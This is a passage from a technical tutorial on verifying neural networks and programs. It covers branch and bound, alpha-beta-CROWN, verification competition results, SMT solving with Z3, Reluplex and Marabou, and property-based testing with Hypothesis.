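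| 0 to 500 | 500 to 1000 | 0 | 0 to 1000 | 0 to 1000 |
| 500 to 1000 | 500 to 1000 | 0 to 500 | 0 to 500 | 0 to 1000 |

In two of the quarters, one input is never smaller than the other, so one neuron is always zero. In the other two, x and y are at most 500 apart, so neither neuron exceeds 500. No quarter can produce more than 1000, and the function does reach 1000, so five interval computations have proved the exact maximum, even though the intervals still don't capture how the two neurons depend on each other.

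If the limit is 900 instead, the function is unsafe, and the search narrows to the two corners of the square where the inputs are furthest apart. The 31st box gives the counterexample x = 31.25, y = 968.75, with an output of 937.5. A verifier that uses zonotopes finds a counterexample sooner. On the whole square, its best candidate was x = 500, y = 500, because the terms that identified the inputs had cancelled. In the quarter where x is at least 500 and y at most 500, both neurons are decided and no terms cancel. The output there is 500 + 250e₁ − 250e₂, which is largest at e₁ = 1 and e₂ = −1. These values give x = 1000 and y = 0, which is a real counterexample.

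### Splitting the inputs

Splitting the input set is the simplest way to branch. It needs only a method for enclosing the program's outputs on a box, so it also works for ordinary code such as `gap_buggy`. The inputs there are whole numbers, and the verifier has to consider the faulty branch only on boxes where x × y could equal 395,497, which lie along a curve. It keeps splitting these boxes until it reaches single points, and finds the bug after at most a few thousand boxes, whereas trying every input would take 1,002,001 runs.

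The method scales poorly with the number of inputs. Halving both inputs of the running example makes four boxes, and halving n inputs makes 2ⁿ. That is 32 boxes for the five inputs of an aircraft collision-avoidance network, and about 10^925 for the 3,072 inputs of a 32-by-32-pixel colour image. A verifier can instead halve one input at a time, choosing the one that matters most, which works well if a few inputs account for most of the uncertainty. But when thousands of pixels each contribute a little, halving one pixel's range barely changes the enclosure.

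Choosing splits well, and shrinking each case before splitting it, can greatly reduce the number of cases to check. Koller and colleagues' verifier estimates how much each possible split would shrink the output enclosure and picks the most promising one. It also discards the part of each case that it has already proved safe. On the collision-avoidance networks, discarding these parts reduced the average number of cases from 1,611 to 652, and the largest number from 133,438 to 36,134.

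Input splitting is not always complete. If every real output is some distance from the unsafe set, small enough boxes will eventually prove it. If the outputs come right up to the edge, the search may never end. An example is the function from the previous section that is always 0:

> ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x) − (x − y)

Suppose any output above 0 is unsafe. On any box with the line x = y running through its middle, both neurons are undecided, and an enclosure that treats them separately extends above 0. Cutting the box produces smaller boxes, but the line runs through the middle of some of those too, so the enclosures shrink towards 0 without ever reaching it.

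Splitting can also miss counterexamples. If an output of exactly 1000 were unsafe in the running example, the only counterexamples would be two corners of the square. The code above tests midpoints, so it would keep splitting boxes near those corners without ever testing the corners themselves.

### Splitting on whether a neuron is active

A verifier can instead split on whether an undecided ReLU is active, as exact star sets do. ReLU is linear in each case, so that neuron no longer needs an approximation. Exact star sets split at every undecided neuron, but branch and bound first tries an enclosure and splits only if that fails, so it can leave most neurons approximated. It may prove a network safe after splitting on a few dozen neurons out of thousands.

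For the function that is always 0, two cases settle the question that input splitting could not settle with any number of boxes. If x is at least y, the first neuron outputs x − y and the second outputs 0, so the result is (x − y) − 0 − (x − y), which is 0. If x is at most y, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs y − x, so the result is again 0.

This kind of splitting is complete for ReLU networks, at least in exact arithmetic. Once the verifier fixes the state of every neuron, the output is a single linear formula and the allowed inputs satisfy a list of linear inequalities. A linear program can then determine whether any of those inputs gives an unsafe output. With n undecided neurons there are at most 2ⁿ cases, so the search always ends, but it may take too long to be practical.

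The better kind of split depends on the network. PyRAT splits the inputs for small problems and the neurons for larger ReLU networks. CORA splits both at once.

### How α,β-CROWN works

α,β-CROWN combines branch and bound with the linear bounds described earlier. The α stands for the adjustable slopes of the lower lines, which the tool improves by gradient ascent, a method that repeatedly nudges each slope in the direction that tightens the bound. The β stands for a second set of adjustable numbers, which bring the split constraints into the calculation.

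A verifier can easily lose these constraints. Suppose it has split on both neurons in the function that is always 0. In one of the four resulting cases, both neurons are active and the function becomes (x − y) − (y − x) − (x − y), which simplifies to x − y. Both neurons can be active only if x − y and y − x are both at least 0, so x must equal y. Ordinary bound propagation ignores this condition. It works backwards to a formula in x and y and then inserts the limits of the whole input square, where x − y can be as large as 1000, so it reports an upper bound of 1000.

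β-CROWN, which Shiqi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds the condition to the formula. Because y − x is at least 0 in this case, adding any non-negative multiple of it can only raise the result:

> x − y ≤ (x − y) + β(y − x) = (1 − β)(x − y)

This gives the old bound of 1000 at β = 0 and the correct answer, 0, at β = 1. Each split neuron gets its own β, and the tool adjusts all of them together with the slopes. Any non-negative values of β give a valid bound, so the tool can stop adjusting as soon as the bound is good enough. If every neuron in a case has a fixed state, the best values give the same bound as a linear program, so the tool often doesn't need a separate solver.

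All of these calculations are matrix operations. Different cases use the same network weights and differ only in their limits, slopes and βs, so a graphics processor can handle a large batch at once. Koller and colleagues measured how much batching helps their zonotope-based verifier on the collision-avoidance networks. Handling one case at a time on an ordinary processor, the verifier took up to 40.1 seconds per problem and solved 95.7% of the problems within the time limit. With batches of 1,024 on a laptop's graphics processor, it took up to 6.9 seconds and solved 99.5%.

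α,β-CROWN has several other ways to reduce the number of cases. It can add cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that rule out impossible combinations of neuron values. For smaller networks, it can hand the problem to a mixed-integer solver, which searches over the on/off states of neurons and uses the tool's own bounds as a starting point. It can also branch on functions other than ReLU.

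*Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, describes a newer addition that uses linear constraints to cut away parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample. This can more than halve both the problem size and the running time when checking that a neural controller keeps a system stable, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025).

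### Why the worst case is hard

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A "yes" answer can be checked quickly with a short hint, and the problem is at least as hard as every other problem whose "yes" answers can be checked this way.

The hint is a list of which neurons are active. Given that list, the network is a linear formula on a region bounded by linear inequalities, and a linear program can search that region for an unsafe output in polynomial time. If a counterexample exists, the list of neurons active on that input leads to it. The hard part is finding the right list among as many as 2ⁿ for a network with n neurons.

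To show that the problem is at least as hard as the rest of NP, we can translate a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each made of three variables or their negations joined by "or". The problem is to find true-or-false values for the variables that make every clause true. We write 1 for true and 0 for false, so "not q" becomes 1 − q. The clause "p or not q or r" becomes

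> 1 − max(1 − p − (1 − q) − r, 0)

If at least one of the three parts is true, the maximum is 0 and the clause has the value 1. If p = 0, q = 1 and r = 0, all three parts are false, so the maximum is 1 and the clause has the value 0. The sum of all the clause values is the number of true clauses.

But a network accepts any number between 0 and 1, not just the two endpoints. If every variable is 1/2, the three parts of each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause has the value 1 and every formula seems to have a solution. To prevent this, we compute a second quantity for each variable t:

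> t − max(2t − 1, 0)

On the permitted range, this rises from 0 at t = 0 to 1/2 at t = 1/2 and falls back to 0 at t = 1, so it is zero only at the endpoints. The network has two outputs, the number of true clauses and the sum of this quantity over all variables. We call an output unsafe if the first equals the total number of clauses and the second is 0. A counterexample is then exactly a solution to the 3-SAT formula, so a fast verifier for ReLU networks would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

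The network needs only one hidden layer, which has c + 2v neurons for a formula with v variables and c clauses. Each clause needs one neuron, and each variable needs two because t also has to pass through a ReLU. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark built this way from 100 random formulas, half with solutions and half without. Its designer knows the right answers in advance, so the benchmark also tests the verifiers.

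Guy Katz and colleagues published the original proof of NP-completeness in their 2017 paper on Reluplex. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired some flaws in that proof and proved that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and simple limits on the inputs and outputs.

A faster algorithm for 3-SAT may not make verification faster, because translating a network's arithmetic into true-or-false variables can produce far more variables than the network has neurons.

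The worst case is a poor guide to a typical network. A collision-avoidance network with 300 neurons has up to 2^300 (about 10^90) combinations of neuron states, but Koller and colleagues needed an average of 652 cases. Most neurons never change state within the input set, and many of the remaining combinations are impossible or fall inside a case that a single enclosure proves safe.

### What verifiers solve in competition

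Researchers have compared their tools every year since 2020 at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP. Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a group of related instances, usually with a total time limit of six hours. The organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. A tool gets 10 points for each property it correctly proves or refutes, no points for "unknown", and a large penalty for a wrong answer. The organisers scale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, which gives small and large benchmarks equal weight.

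Tool developers vote on which benchmarks to include. Benchmarks supported by at least half of the participants form the regular track, and the rest form an extended track. In 2025, there were 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. They included image classifiers, image generators, malware detectors, controllers for aircraft and robots, networks that predict how long an aircraft part will last, and networks that help run power grids or look up database records. The smallest networks had at most a few hundred parameters, and the largest, the image classifier VGG-16, had 138 million.

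Seven tools completed the 2025 competition. α,β-CROWN won the regular track and solved 2,575 instances. NeuralSAT, which builds on techniques from SMT solvers, came second with 2,437, and PyRAT third with 2,092. The 2026 competition, with results presented in Lisbon in July, was larger: 13 tools, and 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 instances. The regular-track results for both years were:

| Tool | 2025 score | 2025 solved | 2026 score | 2026 solved |
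|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 2575 | 2344.0 | 3164 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 2278.6 | 3108 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 2092 | 1813.6 | 2679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 2437 | 1725.5 | 2637 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1101 | 1149.5 | 1991 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1872 | 1055.5 | 1776 |
| Bright | – | – | 1000.5 | 2048 |
| n2v | – | – | 984.5 | 1677 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 665.3 | 1551 |
| ACT | – | – | 650.3 | 1558 |
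| nnenum | 740.3 | 1596 | 489.3 | 1378 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1439 | 450.8 | 559 |
| Agate | – | – | 0 | 254 |

The highest possible score was 1,600 in 2025 and 2,400 in 2026. The benchmarks also changed, so a higher count in 2026 does not by itself mean that a tool improved. SobolBox's totals include "safe" verdicts based on sampling rather than proof. Several of the organisers also develop competing tools, but they publish the scoring scripts and the raw results.

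α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the regular instances in 2026. It had already won every competition from 2021 to 2025, according to Zhou and colleagues. Vibecheck solved 92% in its first year. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines most of the techniques described so far, including zonotopes, star sets, adjustable slopes and a branch-and-bound solver that runs on a graphics processor.

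Kaulen and colleagues observed in 2025 that the best tools seemed to be converging on linear bound propagation with branch and bound, run on graphics processors. Ladner and colleagues reported the same in 2026.

SuperSimple, an entry that Konstantin Kaulen wrote as a simple baseline, gives a rough idea of how much branching contributes. It first searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradients. If that fails, it computes linear bounds with adjustable slopes, but it never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, the best tool, but produced only 544 proofs of safety, 27% as many. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, so branching does not account for the whole difference.

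### What still takes too long

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, but some of its instances change only a single pixel, so few neurons are undecided, while others change all 150,528 input values. The same function can also be easy or hard to verify depending on the network that computes it. A tool called ReluSplitter increases the number of undecided neurons in a network without changing its outputs, and the organisers use the rewritten networks as harder test problems.

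Some fairly small image classifiers remain hard to verify even when their designers train them to be verifiable. Kaulen trained six such networks and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems, or 5%, and on 14% of the problems for one network. Ladner and colleagues warn that better training methods will have limited practical value if nobody can verify the resulting networks in a reasonable time.

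Transformers, the type of network behind language models, add operations that are harder to enclose than ReLU. The image-recognition transformers in the 2025 competition had only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. The competition's sentence classifiers had about 4,000 parameters. Their inputs were lists of numbers that a separate language model had produced from each sentence, and the verifier did not analyse that model.

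*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, published in September 2026, applies CORA to parts of five language models with 124 million to 2.6 billion parameters. It studies interpretable replacement networks, which imitate part of a language model but have internal features that people can label and read. If the imitation is poor, the labels may describe something the model doesn't do. The paper uses CORA to prove a limit on how much a replacement network can differ from the part it imitates.

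The procedure starts with a sentence and its paraphrases. For one word and one layer, it records the list of numbers that the language model computes for each version of the sentence. It uses the smallest box containing all these lists as the input set. A combined network subtracts the replacement's output from the original's, and CORA tries to prove that no entry of the difference exceeds some limit δ anywhere in the box. Repeating the attempt with different values of δ finds the smallest limit that CORA can prove. For one sentence and one layer, this took a median of about 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

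In the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B, with one word replaced by a synonym, CORA proved a median limit of 0.225 on the difference. A search for bad inputs found a median difference of 0.055, so the true worst case is typically between the two. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, the range widened to between 0.187 and 1.935. In GPT-2, the proven limits were much larger in later layers. The differences found by the search grew too, so loose enclosures cannot fully explain the increase.

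These proofs cover one layer at a time. The boxes come from paraphrases run through the model, not from an enclosure of everything the earlier layers could produce. An untested paraphrase could therefore produce numbers outside the box, where the proof does not apply. Even for GPT-2, which has 12 layers, an enclosure carried through from the first layer often becomes too loose to be useful.

The paper proposes connecting the layers by proving that every possible output of one layer lies inside the box used for the next. This would combine the 12 separate proofs for GPT-2 into one about the whole model. The boxes are still too small for this, by a factor of about five at GPT-2's sixth layer. Gemma 2 2B, the largest model in the study, has 26 layers to connect and about 20 times as many parameters as GPT-2.

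## Asking an SMT solver for a counterexample

Set propagation starts with the inputs and works out the possible outputs. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver instead starts with a description of a counterexample: its inputs lie within the limits, its output follows from the program's arithmetic, and that output is unsafe. A theory here is a type of value together with its rules, such as real numbers, machine integers or strings.

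### Writing the question as a formula

Z3, a widely used SMT solver, has a Python interface. This code describes a counterexample for the network version of the running example:

```python
from z3 import Reals, Solver, If

x, y, a, b, out = Reals("x y a b out")
s = Solver()
s.add(0 <= x, x <= 1000, 0 <= y, y <= 1000)  # input limits
s.add(a == If(x - y >= 0, x - y, 0))         # neuron a
s.add(b == If(y - x >= 0, y - x, 0))         # neuron b
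s.add(out == a + b)                          # output
s.add(out > 1200)                            # unsafe
print(s.check())                             # unsat
```

The five names stand for unknown numbers, so `==` states an equation instead of testing one. The answer `unsat` means no numbers meet all the conditions, so the network is safe. If the last condition is `out > 900`, Z3 prints `sat` and `s.model()` gives a solution, such as x = 1000 and y = 0, which anyone can check by running the network. Replacing `Reals` with `Ints` poses the same question about the Python function `gap`.

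We want to prove that the output is at most 1200. The solver searches for a violation, so the last condition is that the output is greater than 1200.

Albarghouthi shows that the formula grows in proportion to the number of nodes and connections in the network. For ReLU networks the translation is exact, meaning that the solutions of the network's part of the formula are exactly the runs of the network. Smooth activation functions are harder to encode. For the S-shaped sigmoid, he cuts the input range into pieces and allows any output between the function's values at the two ends of each piece. If a piece runs from 0 to 1, for example, any input in it can produce any output from 0.5 to about 0.73. An "unsatisfiable" result is still a proof, but a solution may be a false alarm, as with an enclosure.

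### How the solver searches

A linear program can handle inequalities that must all hold at once. It cannot handle the "or" inside each ReLU, which is either active or inactive. Most SMT solvers therefore divide the work using a scheme called DPLL(T). A SAT solver, which deals only in true-or-false variables, chooses the cases, and a theory solver checks the arithmetic of each case. (The letters DPLL are the initials of the four people behind a SAT algorithm from the early 1960s, and T stands for the theory.)

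For the running example, let A mean "neuron a is active" and B mean "neuron b is active". The solver repeats these steps:

1. Work out which variables the known clauses already force to be true or false.
2. Give the theory solver the inequalities that go with the current choices.
3. If they contradict each other, find the choices responsible and add a clause that forbids the combination. Then undo enough choices to satisfy the new clause. If there are no choices left to undo, return "unsatisfiable".
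4. If there is no contradiction, choose a value for another variable. If every variable already has one, return "satisfiable" and the numbers that the theory solver found.

Suppose the solver first sets A to true and B to false. The output is then x − y, which is at most 1000 because x is at most 1000 and y is at least 0. This contradicts the condition that the output is above 1200, so the solver adds the clause "not A, or B".

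A is still true, so the clause forces B to be true. The output is then (x − y) + (y − x), which is 0, and the solver adds the clause "not A, or not B". The two clauses together rule out A, whatever B is.

When A is false, x is less than y. B must then be true, because B could be false only if y were less than x. The output is y − x, which is again at most 1000. The solver has now refuted all four activation cases with linear arithmetic and has no choices left to undo, so it returns "unsatisfiable".

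Every contradiction here involved both neurons, so each clause removed only one case. In a large network, a contradiction may depend on a few neurons out of thousands, and the clause then removes every case with the same choices for those neurons. If the fifth of eight choices caused the contradiction, the solver can also undo the sixth, seventh and eighth together, without trying their alternatives.

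Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, give figures for a network with 62,464 neurons. The average learned clause involved 16 of them, so it ruled out 2^62,448 combinations of neuron states, which is only one in 65,536 of the total. Clauses become more useful when they force further choices, as they did for A and B.

### Finding the hidden bug

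The formula for `gap_buggy` has an extra choice. Either x × y = 395,497 and the output is 5000, or x × y ≠ 395,497 and the output is a + b. The four cases above rule out the second option, so the solver must find x and y whose product is 395,497.

This is no longer linear arithmetic, because it multiplies one unknown by another. But the inputs are whole numbers up to 1000, which fit in 10 bits, and their product fits in 20. We can therefore pose the question in the theory of bit vectors, which treats numbers as fixed-length strings of bits:

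```python
from z3 import BitVecs, Solver, ULE

x, y = BitVecs("x y", 20)
s = Solver()
s.add(ULE(x, 1000), ULE(y, 1000))   # unsigned "at most"
s.add(x * y == 395497)
print(s.check(), s.model())         # sat, with 617 and 641
```

SMT solvers commonly solve such formulas by turning the multiplication into a circuit and giving each bit its own true-or-false variable. The SAT solver can then deduce some bits without guessing. The product is odd, so both inputs must be odd, which excludes three quarters of the pairs. The product's second-lowest bit is 0, so the second-lowest bits of x and y must be equal, which excludes half of the rest. The higher bits involve carries and require more guessing, but the search space is small.

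With too few bits, the solver can return a false counterexample. In 10-bit arithmetic, results wrap around at 1024, so 395,497 becomes 233. The solver could then return x = 1 and y = 233, although the real function correctly returns 232 for that pair. Larger numbers are also a problem because the solver has to factorise the product. With 1,024-bit inputs, the same few lines would describe a factorisation far too hard for any SMT solver.

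### What each theory costs

A theory is decidable if some algorithm always stops with the right answer. The first six rows of this table are for formulas without quantifiers ("for every" and "there exists").

| Theory | Example | Decidable | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear real arithmetic | x − y > 1200 | yes | NP-complete, but polynomial if there is no "or" |
| Linear integer arithmetic | 2x + 3y = 7 | yes | NP-complete even with no "or" |
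| Bit vectors | x × y = 395,497 in 20 bits | yes | NP-complete for a fixed number of bits; multiplication is slow |
| Floating point | x + 1 = x with rounding | yes | NP-complete for a fixed format; large circuits |
| Nonlinear real arithmetic | x² + y² < 1 | yes | doubly exponential for the usual method |
| Nonlinear integer arithmetic | x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 | only if the variables have limits | no general algorithm without limits |
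| Formulas with quantifiers | for every x there is a larger y | depends on the theory | usually much higher |

Worst-case complexity is a poor guide to how fast solvers run in practice. Linear real arithmetic is NP-complete, yet Albarghouthi points out that solvers can handle large formulas in it. He reports that machine arithmetic takes solvers more work in practice, even though it is finite. For this reason, most verifiers model networks with real numbers, although the networks run on machine numbers.

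Alfred Tarski proved that polynomial inequalities over the real numbers are decidable. Adding the sine function makes the problem undecidable. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in the 1990s that real arithmetic with the exponential function, which appears in the sigmoid, is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, a statement in number theory, is true. The claim in Albarghouthi's textbook that the exponential function also makes the problem undecidable is therefore too strong.

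Yuri Matiyasevich showed in 1970 that the problem is undecidable for integers, even when the formula contains only polynomial equations. A short equation such as x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 can be very hard to solve. Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found the first known solution only in 2019, and each of its three numbers has 17 digits. `gap_buggy` is decidable even if the formula uses ordinary integers instead of bits, because limits on every variable leave finitely many combinations to try.

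The reachability question doesn't need a "for every" quantifier, because the solver is looking for a single input. Other design questions need one, such as whether some controller setting keeps the output safe for every input. Linear arithmetic remains decidable with quantifiers, but deciding it takes much more computation. Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that first-order logic in general is undecidable.

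### Why a solver may not answer

Even in a decidable theory, the solver can run out of time or memory. It can also return "unknown" because it has no complete method for the formula. In nonlinear integer arithmetic, it may try a set of heuristics and stop when they fail. For formulas with quantifiers, solvers commonly replace "for every x" with particular values of x and look for a contradiction, which would prove the formula unsatisfiable. If none appears, another value might still produce one, so the solver often cannot conclude that a solution exists. Neither a timeout nor an "unknown" is evidence that the program is safe.

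### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

The aircraft networks in earlier sections come from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had a table of over 2 GB that listed the best manoeuvre for each situation, which was a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware. To replace it, they trained 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 MB. Each network has five inputs, 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers, and five outputs that score the possible manoeuvres.

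In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) first tested general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems involving two of the networks. Each problem was to determine whether one output could reach a given value, and in every case it could. With four hours per problem, the SMT solvers Z3 and CVC4 solved none, and Yices and MathSAT solved two each. Gurobi, an optimisation program, solved three. Katz and colleagues attributed the SMT solvers' results to slow exact arithmetic and the lack of direct support for ReLU. Reluplex solved all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds on each.

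Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a value for every variable and repairs the values that break a limit, one at a time. Reluplex also lets a neuron's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input, and repairs these mismatches in the same way. It splits a neuron into active and inactive cases only if repairs keep failing.

Suppose that outputs of 900 or more are unsafe in the running example. Reluplex could start with every value at 0 and proceed as follows:

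1. The output is too low, so raise it to 900.
2. The output must equal a + b, so raise a to 900.
3. Neuron a must equal ReLU(x − y), so raise x − y to 900.
4. This requires x = 900 while y stays at 0. Now y − x is −900, and b is already at its correct value of 0.

All the conditions hold, so x = 900 and y = 0 is a counterexample. The solver found it without splitting a neuron. If only outputs above 1200 are unsafe, Reluplex would keep repairing one neuron and breaking the other, because neuron a can supply at most 1000 and b must be 0 whenever a is positive. In the experiments, it split a neuron after five such repairs.

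The main experiment tested ten properties. One was the rule quoted earlier, that the score for doing nothing must stay at or below 1,500 when the other aircraft is far away and slow. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The proofs took about 110 hours in total and needed 1.5 million splits. For another property, Reluplex found an input where a network disagreed with the original table, which confirmed a fault that simulations had also shown. Reluplex could not settle a third property, that one network never advises a sharp turn when the aircraft are far apart vertically, because it was too hard.

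Reluplex was an early system. According to Katz and colleagues, the dedicated tools before it could handle at most one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Faster verifiers now exist, and the one that Koller and colleagues built solves almost all of its test problems on the ACAS Xu networks within seconds. General-purpose SMT solvers are still much slower on this task. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reports that CVC5, the successor to CVC4, solved no ACAS Xu problem within two hours.

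### Marabou

Marabou began as a rewrite of Reluplex, and *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes how it has changed since. It now adds up how far each neuron's output is from the ReLU of its input and tries to reduce the total to zero, rather than repairing one neuron at a time. If the total reaches zero, Marabou has found a counterexample. If the search stalls, it splits the neuron with the largest estimated effect on the total.

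Marabou also uses set propagation. Each time it reaches a new case, it computes CROWN-type linear bounds and passes them to the search. These bounds may show that a neuron is always active or always inactive in that case, so the search doesn't need to split on it.

An SMT-style tool can handle unusual network designs because its input is a list of constraints rather than a fixed type of network. Wu and colleagues describe the use of one such tool, Marabou, on Decima, a neural network that schedules jobs on a shared computing cluster. The property to verify was that users cannot get a job scheduled earlier by lying about the resources it needs. Marabou proved this for most of the job profiles tested and found violations for some.

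### Set-based bounds inside DPLL(T)

Marabou had bounds and case splitting but, at first, no clause learning. Duong and colleagues' NeuralSAT combines all three. Its theory solver uses linear programming and set propagation to check each case. If the enclosure for a case doesn't touch the unsafe set, the case is impossible, and NeuralSAT learns a clause from it.

Their worked example is a network with two hidden neurons:

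> c = ReLU(−0.5x + 0.5y + 1)
>
> d = ReLU(x + y − 1)
>
> output = d − c − 1

The input x lies between −1 and 1, y lies between −2 and 2, and the output should never exceed 0. NeuralSAT proves this in four rounds:

1. Set propagation gives an upper bound of 1 for the output, which isn't low enough.
2. NeuralSAT tries making d inactive. The bound drops to −1, so this case has no counterexample, and the tool learns that d must be active.
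3. With d active, x + y is above 1. The weighted sum in c is then at least 0.5, so c must be active too, and NeuralSAT doesn't need to split it. The bound is now 0.5, still slightly too high.
4. With both neurons active, the output is 1.5x + 0.5y − 3, which is at most −0.5. A linear program confirms that no counterexample exists.

NeuralSAT also restarts if it has examined 300 cases or spent 50 seconds without an answer. It drops its choices, keeps the learned clauses and tries the neurons in a different order. On 60 hard image-classification problems, it solved 58 with restarts and 38 without. Both versions learned clauses, so this comparison doesn't measure the benefit of learning them. α,β-CROWN solved all 60 without clause learning, so fast bounds were enough on those problems.

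PICID tests clause learning more directly by adding it, along with a modern SAT solver, to a version of Marabou that records a proof of each "unsatisfiable" answer. Across four sets of problems, PICID reached these answers between 2.3 and 5 times faster on average. The results were mixed for problems with counterexamples, and on one set PICID ran at 0.66 times the original speed.

In the same experiments, PICID had 90 minutes for each of 180 ACAS Xu problems. It solved 137, or 155 when it divided the work among 16 processor cores. NeuralSAT solved all 180. Isac and colleagues attribute the gap to set-based methods, which PICID leaves out because it is hard to write detailed proofs for them. The tools differ in other ways, but an earlier result fits this explanation. In tests by Duong and colleagues, a 2021 version of Marabou with set-based bounds solved 184 of 186 ACAS Xu problems, as many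 as NeuralSAT, though it could not handle the larger image networks in those tests.

Learned clauses can also save work when an engineer checks the same network many times, for example to find the largest change to an image that leaves its label intact. If a combination of neuron states is impossible for one input set, it is also impossible for any subset of it. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) had Marabou reuse clauses from earlier checks, which made it up to 1.9 times faster.

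### Are reachability and SMT rival methods?

The best network verifiers combine set propagation and constraint solving, which textbooks and surveys often present as separate families. That division fairly describes a single pass of interval arithmetic and a formula handed to Z3.

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) classifies Reluplex, published the same year, as a special case of branch and bound. Reluplex splits on neurons and discards a case when a simplified version of the problem has no solution. A set-based verifier does the same, using an enclosure as the simplified version.

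Since then the tools have come to share techniques. NeuralSAT computes its bounds with auto_LiRPA, the same library that α,β-CROWN uses, and α,β-CROWN has a feature called BICCOS that resembles clause learning. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) describes how BICCOS derives new inequalities from cases the verifier has already proved safe. For instance, if neurons a and b cannot both be active, their states (1 for active, 0 for inactive) add up to at most 1. Elsaleh and colleagues say their method can be added to any verifier that uses branch and bound.

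The combination works because a false alarm only makes the solver split again. The solver can therefore use fast, loose bounds in most cases and exact arithmetic in the few that need it.

An enclosure that fails to prove safety still bounds every output, while an SMT solver that runs out of time usually returns nothing usable. A satisfiability check also doesn't search for the largest output, although Z3 has a separate optimiser that can find it for the running example.

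The SMT solver's advantage is the range of things a formula can describe. Albarghouthi gives the example of a program that prepares text for a neural network. A solver can check both in one formula by combining a theory of strings for the program with linear arithmetic for the network. A verifier that uses only boxes and zonotopes cannot represent the text.

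## Property-based testing and what a passed test shows

Property-based testing only needs to run the program, so it works on anything Python can call, including code that reads files or processes text. Set propagation and SMT solving need a description of every operation in the program.

Koen Claessen and John Hughes popularised property-based testing in 2000 with QuickCheck, a Haskell library. The main property-based testing library for Python is Hypothesis.

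### Writing and running a test

This test checks the running example:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

coordinate = st.integers(0, 1000)

@given(coordinate, coordinate)
def test_gap(x, y):
    assert gap(x, y) <= 1200
```

The expression `st.integers(0, 1000)` is a strategy, which is Hypothesis' name for a generator. Using it for both x and y describes the input set. The `assert` line checks the property, which here is that the output stays out of the unsafe set. The `@given` line turns the function into a test that Hypothesis calls repeatedly with new values of x and y. Developers can build strategies for complicated data out of simple ones. For example, `st.lists(coordinate)` generates lists of whole numbers from 0 to 1000.

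According to Hypothesis' *API Reference*, the library works through several phases:

1. Run any inputs that the developer has listed by hand with `@example`.
2. Rerun failures saved from earlier runs.
3. Generate new inputs until one fails or until 100 have passed. The developer can change this number.
4. Shrink a failing input, which means looking for a simpler input that also fails.
5. Look for an explanation, such as a line of code that ran in every failing case and in no passing case.

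The function `gap` passes this test. If outputs above 900 were unsafe instead, and the test failed at x = 37 and y = 982, Hypothesis would try simpler inputs and keep any that still failed. Smaller whole numbers count as simpler, so it should end at x = 0 and y = 901. An example in the documentation tests the false claim that every number in a list is zero. Hypothesis finds the failing list [−1198601713, −67, 116, −29578], drops all but the first number, and simplifies that number in steps until the list is [1].

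A shrunk input is easier to understand, but it can make a failure look milder than it is. For example, the output at x = 0 and y = 901 is only 1 above the limit, although the function can exceed it by 100. In `gap_buggy`, only two inputs fail, so shrinking can at most swap 641 and 617.

Hypothesis saves the failing input on disk and tries it early in the next run, so the developer can quickly check whether a fix works. Hypothesis' *Changelog* describes this store as a cache that new versions may invalidate. To keep a test case permanently, the developer should copy it into an `@example` line.

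Hypothesis uses different settings on servers that automatically test every change to a project. It saves no failures there, and it derives its random choices from the test function, so every run uses the same inputs until someone updates the test, Python or Hypothesis. A test that tries 100 inputs per run and has passed every day for a year may have tried only 100 different inputs.

What a passed test shows also depends on the property. A function that always returned 0 would pass `gap(x, y) <= 1200`. The stricter property `gap(x, y) == abs(x - y)` would catch that mistake, because it compares the function with a trusted implementation. *Property-based testing in Python* (de Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues, 2026) classified a random sample of 367 Hypothesis tests from open-source projects. The most common kind of property, found in about 30% of the tests, compared the code with a trusted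 implementation. Only 16 tests, or 4.4%, checked that outputs stayed within limits.

### How rare failures must be after a clean run

Suppose we draw inputs independently from a fixed distribution, and each draw has probability p of failing. The chance that all n draws pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
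>
> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

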